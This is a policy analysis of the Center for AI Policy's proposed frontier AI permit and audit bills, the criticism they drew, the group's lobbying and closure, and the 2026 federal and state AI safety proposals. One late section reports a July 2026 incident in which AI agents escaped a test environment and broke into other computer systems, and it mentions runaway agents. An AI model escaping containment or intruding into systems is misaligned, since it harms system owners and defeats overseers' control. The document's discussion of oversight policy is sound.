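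The challenger would also have to show that the permit system restricted what a model expresses, not just what it does. The government could fairly easily argue that a rule against deploying a system that copies itself onto other computers regulates function. That argument would be harder to make for a rule against a system that explains how to make a pathogen, because explanation is ordinarily speech. National security might still justify such a rule, but the government would have to prove a grave danger.

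Finally, courts distrust speech licenses that leave officials free to favor or punish particular applicants. RAAIA gave companies a 60-day target and a route to court, which would help its defense, but it also let panels consider an applicant's reputation. Duffield's objection is therefore strongest against deployment permits for chatbots and open models and weak against permits for hardware, and the case law doesn't support a word as strong as "abjectly."

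### Mowshowitz on the agency's discretion

Mowshowitz also objected to the reputation factor, though not on free speech grounds. A company could meet every written requirement and still not be entitled to a permit. He thought officials could use this discretion to lock out newcomers or refuse someone they disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example. He disliked the scoring system too, because a company might spend a fortune on a model without knowing what score it needed. He wanted more of the factors turned into definite requirements.

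But he also saw that a company's lawyers can satisfy the letter of a technical rule while defeating its purpose, so rules that leave no room for judgment have to be much stricter to give the same protection. He eventually accepted broad discretion for the agency, provided that Congress gave it more guidance and better oversight.

Mowshowitz also objected that a developer who expected a refusal might do better not to apply, because using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit was a misdemeanor, while going ahead after a refusal was a felony. He thought the appeals process gave companies too many chances, since he considered a wrongly granted permit more dangerous than a wrongly refused one. He also thought the civil liability provisions probably went too far. But he defended the emergency powers because he could not see what else a president should do about an imminent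 threat from an AI system.

Overall, he thought RAAIA was a serious bill that needed work. An acquaintance with experience in political causes read it at his request and called it "a very good v1", but thought that creating a new agency instead of using an existing one was a serious mistake.

The government can also exercise this kind of discretion without a permit law. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". Companies blocked this way have less protection than under RAAIA, which at least provided for published scoring rules, a deadline and an appeal.

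### What changed in RAIA

CAIP released the second bill, RAIA, on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe wrote that it relied more on private auditors and less on "bureaucracy and administrative law", partly to suit a Republican Congress. According to the announcement (Center for AI Policy, 2025), the bill would exempt developers who spent less than $1 billion on training, and narrow AI with limited applications. Everyone else would need an independent auditor to confirm that a system had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A small Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

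The new scope addressed much of the criticism of RAAIA by excluding weather models and nearly all open-source projects. But it also excluded fairly cheap models, even dangerous ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman once said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so a company could have spent several times that amount and remained exempt.

RAIA also regulated the chip trade much more lightly. Wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have a reporting duty that Green-Lowe called "very modest". Someone who wanted 20,000 chips without triggering a report would have to buy from more than 200 wholesalers, each selling fewer than 100. The largest data centers would have to meet minimum security standards and know who their customers were. Green-Lowe wanted the government to know who was accumulating chips, partly so that it could order a pause quickly if it ever decided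 on one.

Under the liability rules, if a model developer, a plug-in maker and a user together caused a catastrophe, each could owe the full damages. This would stop a rich developer from shifting the blame to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf when a model created a major security risk, but private groups could sue under the bill only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Groups with smaller losses would have to rely on existing law.

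Green-Lowe thought liability was useful even for a company that held a permit, because the company would always know more about its model than the government did. The threat of a lawsuit would give it a reason to act on what it knew. But that threat weakens as the disaster grows, because a company cannot pay more than it has. For disasters as large as those that most concerned CAIP, prevention would depend almost entirely on the audit and the permit.

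### A $2 billion model and a $400 million model

Suppose a company has spent $2 billion on training a general-purpose model and wants to sell access to it. Under RAIA it would go through these steps:

1. The company checks whether the bill applies. It has spent more than $1 billion, and the model is not a narrow tool, so it needs a permit.
2. It hires an independent auditor, who tests the model and examines the safeguards against catastrophic harm.
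3. If the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate, the company has to improve them or give up on deployment. If the auditor is satisfied, the company submits the audit to the Frontier AI Administration.
4. The agency's own specialists check whether the audit is accurate and complete. They can accept it, require further safeguards, or refuse the permit.
5. With a permit, the company can deploy the model, but it remains liable for a catastrophe. Without one, it has a $2 billion model that it may not release.

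A company that has spent $400 million could skip all of this and release its model the day training ends. Under RAAIA, a $400 million model in 2024 would probably have been close enough to the frontier to need all four permits. CAIP's announcement exempted *developers* who spend less than $1 billion, so a company with three $400 million models would be exempt only if the bill didn't add their costs together.

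The refusal in the last step comes after the model has been trained. CAIP's summary of RAIA mentions permits only for deployment, while RAAIA would have required one before training started. By the time the agency refuses, a thief could steal the weights, though the security rules for data centers would help. The company could also keep using the model internally for AI research. One of CAIP's three main fears was an intelligence explosion, which could begin that way before anyone applied for a deployment permit. The government would then have only its emergency powers, which the bill limited to cases where a system was already causing catastrophic harm or escaping control.

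### Would mandatory audits make auditors stronger?

Some developers hired outside evaluators in 2025, but Green-Lowe thought those evaluators had little bargaining power. A company with no duty to commission an audit can set whatever terms it likes. He said most evaluators got a preview version that lacked some of the commercial model's capabilities, and often too little time to test it. An evaluator who complained could lose the work, and the company could release the model anyway.

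RAIA would change this by making the audit necessary. If the agency rejects superficial audits, a company that gives its auditor three days with a prototype risks losing its permit. The auditor can then insist on the final model and report problems honestly, knowing that the developer may have to fix them.

This argument is convincing about auditors as a group, but any single auditor is in a weak position because the company can look for a more lenient firm. The credit rating agencies that failed before 2008 were in the same position. Green-Lowe's safeguard was the government review. If the agency regularly rejected a lenient firm's reports, companies would have no reason to hire that firm.

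That works only if the agency can recognize a bad audit, which requires staff who understand frontier models about as well as the auditors do. Green-Lowe therefore gave the office special powers to recruit technical staff and pay them closer to market salaries. A later House bill would intervene earlier by having the Commerce Department license and oversee the auditing organizations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). RAIA would be stronger with a similar provision. A House draft of June 2026 had a different weakness. It relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto, as IAPP's *A view from DC* observes.

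### Fixed thresholds

Any number in a statute can become outdated. Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power and money. If the cost of a given capability fell by half each year, a model that cost $2 billion in 2025 would cost $500 million in 2027 and no longer need an audit. As budgets rise, on the other hand, ordinary models eventually cross a threshold that Congress meant for exceptional ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* still describes computing power as one of the best available ways to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

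A reader of Green-Lowe's May 2025 essay objected that the bill wrote into law the kind of detail that belongs in regulations. Green-Lowe replied that the bill let the agency change the technical definitions by regulation, expressly to keep up with improvements such as more efficient algorithms. It also created a deputy administrator whose main job would be to keep the standards current. The reader answered that the bill's methods of governance might also become outdated, which is true of nearly any law.

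Green-Lowe's reply answers most of the objection, but changing a regulation takes time and companies can challenge it in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that two recent legal developments make quick updates harder. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and under the "major questions doctrine" they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. CAIP had anticipated the second problem in RAAIA, which stated that Congress intended to delegate broad authority over AI risks.

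That delegation was part of the section Chilson had singled out as an attempt to escape Congress and the courts. An agency that can quickly lower a threshold can also quickly regulate more models, so a bill cannot fully satisfy both Chilson and the critics of fixed thresholds. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in 2026 let officials raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. If dangerous models came to need less compute than that, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

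## Putting the case to Congress, 2024 to 2026

CAIP needed members of Congress to adopt its model bills, and most of its work was talking to their staff. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic risk to public safety, or had never heard the argument explained calmly enough to consider it. CAIP's two lobbyists had to cover 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. They tried to meet for half an hour every quarter with most of the staff who handled AI policy.

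### Public safety and "a second pair of eyes"

In these meetings CAIP presented binding rules as a way to protect public safety and national security. Green-Lowe described outside review as "a second pair of eyes" on a company's work, which made it sound like an ordinary precaution. The private auditors in the 2025 bill had a similar appeal for Republicans, who by then controlled both chambers.

CAIP also approached staffers through subjects they already cared about. It held panels on AI and music, education or national security, and happy hours where staffers could meet researchers. Green-Lowe thought that people who looked closely at almost any aspect of AI would see some of its more threatening risks.

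In February 2025, 14 university teams came to Capitol Hill to show staffers interactive demonstrations of AI risks. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. The students also helped CAIP with a political weakness. Congressional offices kept asking what other groups thought of its policies and which part of the public it represented, and CAIP lost credibility when it had no good answer.

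### The Senate roadmap and the House report

Congress spent much of this period on two reports. In May 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and left legislation to the committees. A bipartisan House task force published a 273-page report that December.

Green-Lowe criticized the House report in The Hill, a Washington newspaper. The Center for AI Policy's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) summarizes his argument that the report was thoughtful but used the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. In May he extended the criticism to both documents, writing that neither proposed legislation that would meaningfully address existential risk, beyond saying in the broadest terms that terrorists and rogue states should not get AI help with weapons. He found the words "existential" and "alignment"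 only in two footnotes, which dismissed the danger as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

Counting words is a crude test, since a report can deal with bioweapons without calling them catastrophic. His complaint about the missing legislation is stronger, because two years of study had not produced even an outline of duties for developers. But that study may have prepared at least one member to go further. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the House task force, co-led the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In the sponsors' announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, he said the bill required "transparency, independent evaluation, and timely reporting of serious safety incidents".

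### What Green-Lowe told effective altruists about a pause

Green-Lowe wrote his May 2025 essay for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. He argued that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect humanity better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce one. But when CAIP raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When it discussed mandatory audits, staff invited it to come back, meet more senior people and comment on draft bills. CAIP therefore asked for the strongest measures it thought Congress would consider.

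He also gave supporters of a pause a reason to back the bill. If the government ordered a halt tomorrow, it would not know who owned the advanced chips, who was leasing data centers, or how to decide which models counted as advanced. It would need months to hire experts and agree on standards. The 2025 bill would start the hiring and data collection immediately, which would remove most of a "potentially fatal delay". He wrote that CAIP was not advocating a pause.

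Staffers who heard about a second pair of eyes got a different reason to support the bill than donors who read the essay. CAIP had not hidden the donors' reason. It had called for a "stop button" when it introduced itself in 2023, the bill openly included emergency powers, and anyone could read the essay. But an office might want audits without wanting to make a halt easier, and Green-Lowe did not say how often his lobbyists mentioned that the bill could be used for a halt.

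### Why he wanted a federal statute

Green-Lowe expected state laws to restrain companies somewhat better than promises did. But he feared that the federal government would override those laws, either through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, or through political pressure.

Green-Lowe's example of pressure was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Green-Lowe pointed to lobbying by California's members of Congress. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Governors seldom cite lobbying in a veto message, so Newsom's explanation does not refute Green-Lowe,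 but Green-Lowe gave no evidence that the lobbying decided the outcome.

He also argued that companies could outspend the states. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, he wrote, while the Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million. But Meta spent that money lobbying the federal government, so the figure is at least as good a reason to worry about Congress.

The states have since done more than seemed likely after the veto. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California can also fine a company that breaks its own published framework, which gives some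 legal force to what used to be a voluntary policy. But the company still writes the framework, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials block a release. In November 2026, California officials proposed going further, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in the laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Green-Lowe was right that Washington would try to override state laws. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. In September, Senate negotiators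 offered a similar draft that would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws, as described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December.

The executive branch moved faster than Congress. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and the administration already operates something like prior approval of new models. Within months, a president had put in place rough versions of the two main features of CAIP's 2025 bill, though the next president could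 abandon both.

### The China objection

Many opponents of AI regulation say that it would hand the lead to China. Besides arguing that his security rules would slow the flow of technology to China, Green-Lowe answered with three propositions:

- **A:** China is rational enough to avoid building a misaligned superintelligence, whatever the United States does.
- **B:** A developer that pursues superintelligence recklessly will still end up with a system that adopts its creators' values.
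- **C:** China is so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would let it overtake the United States.

If A is true, he argued, the United States gains by being careful too. Rushing makes sense only if B and C are both true. If B is false, the winner builds a system that is terrible for everyone, and if C is false, the three weeks make no difference. He thought the moderate chance that A is true outweighed the very small chance that B and C are both true.

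Comparing these probabilities doesn't settle the question, because one outcome may be worse than the other. Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of being true, and B and C together have a 1 percent chance. Suppose also that, if A is true, the extra testing lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Testing would then prevent an expected 0.003 catastrophes (0.3 × 0.01) and cause an expected 0.01 defeats by China. Although A is 30 times as likely as B and C together, testing is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than about three times as bad as the defeat.

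People who expect the catastrophe to be human extinction will readily accept that, but those who expect a serious accident we could recover from may not. If testing lowered the risk by ten percentage points, it would be worthwhile even for a catastrophe a third as bad as losing to China. Whether testing is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how well the audits work, which Green-Lowe leaves out of his comparison.

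Green-Lowe may also understate the delay in Proposition C. A company that releases four major models a year could lose twelve weeks if each audit held up work on the next model, though much of the testing could probably run in parallel. If China is reckless and Proposition B is false, American caution cannot prevent a Chinese disaster. Green-Lowe's support for an international agreement answers that case better than his three propositions do.

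### CAIP's results and closure

By May 2025, CAIP had counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 press appearances. That is about four meetings a week for a group that averaged six full-time staff. These are CAIP's own figures, and they measure effort more than influence.

Green-Lowe's best evidence of influence was that three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. The edits included giving a safety office more power and placing new authority in an agency able to use it. He declined to name the offices because doing so would breach Washington norms, so outsiders cannot check the claim. None of the three bills passed. He did name Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed. Kean later wrote to AI chief executives about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe said the letter echoed language from CAIP's candidate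 survey.

The reader who had called the 2025 bill too prescriptive also corrected two claims in the essay. Green-Lowe had written that a bill on synthetic DNA would make federally funded laboratories verify their customers' identities, but the bill only asked NIST to develop standards. He admitted confusing it with a section of Biden's executive order. He had also written that the three edited bills failed because almost nothing passed in that Congress. The reader replied that many bills had passed inside larger packages, but agreed that the session was unusually slow. If so, the slow session only partly explains why the three bills failed, and they may also have lacked support or priority.

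The essay was an appeal for money. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, and its funding had fallen by more than half in 2025. CAIP closed soon afterwards. Green-Lowe said that eight funders had turned it down without specific criticism, and he blamed a wider preference among AI safety donors for research over advocacy. CAIP's tax status also hurt its fundraising, because one likely donor had just decided to limit grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

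Others offered different explanations. One commenter suspected that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their wealthy backers had scared donors away. Another wondered whether donors with ties to AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but noted that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP. A former staff member agreed that donors set the bar for advocacy too high, but also blamed CAIP for hiring too quickly, putting people in unsuitable jobs and lacking technical expertise. The former staff member added that disagreements over CAIP's direction had contributed to the early departure of two founding members.

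The former staff member's account is the most persuasive, partly because its author had reason to defend the group. A general dislike of advocacy also does not easily explain why several donors had written CAIP six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour call.

### The "warning shot" forecast

Green-Lowe thought that, beyond good arguments, Congress would need either a mass movement, which was many years away, or a "warning shot", a disaster small enough for normal government to survive but large enough to change what Congress thought necessary. His precedents included the September 11 attacks, which led to the PATRIOT Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act. He believed that AI safety advocates had wasted an opening in spring 2023 because they had neither a bill nor political contacts ready. CAIP was supposed to have both ready for the next opening.

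In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other computer systems. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, cited the incident that week in the announcement of the FRONTIER Act. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that rogue agents were "harbingers" of the threat and that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies. Days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

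Legislation moved more slowly. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. By early December, Congress had still not passed a binding frontier safety law. But it is too soon to call the forecast wrong. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, while Dodd-Frank took 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

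The July incident is also hard to separate from the other events of 2026. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had already called for a national law with independent audits. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues describe how, by November, people were also alarmed by evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily with them.

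The July incident probably added urgency to a campaign that had already begun. Green-Lowe was right that events would get Congress's attention when lobbying had not, though some of those events were announcements of AI capabilities rather than disasters. By then CAIP had been closed for about a year, so it could not use the opportunity it had prepared for.

### The 2026 bills compared with CAIP's 2025 bill

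By 4 December 2026 there were three main proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Green-Lowe considered this blocking power essential, and the House's June draft had lacked it. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

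Hashim and colleagues do not credit CAIP with any of this. The similarities are weak evidence of its influence, because Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licenses and audits before CAIP published a bill.

The MONITOR Act is the closest to CAIP's 2025 bill. Independent organizations would examine advanced models, and a developer would need approval before release. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organizations but sets no binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder for officials to justify blocking a particular model. Its July version set a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A month-long violation would therefore cost at most about $30 million, which is small for a company that spends $2 billion training a model.

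The SAFE AI Act would go further than CAIP did by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. That would help close the gap that CAIP's deployment permits left. Government evaluators would also prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but the government would have to recruit many more specialists.

The liability rules differ too. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a business damaged by a runaway agent might well have a claim. CAIP's bill let private groups sue only after losing at least $1 billion.

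The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the federal testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. About 18 months after Green-Lowe wrote that staff ended meetings when he mentioned a pause, Maloy, a Republican member of Congress, had put her name to a draft that would grant CAISI this power.

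She was the only Republican formally backing any of the three. Obernolte had co-led the original FRONTIER Act but had not joined the stronger version, although Trahan said they were still talking. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, so they will control both chambers from January 2027. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act would take 18 months to come into effect.
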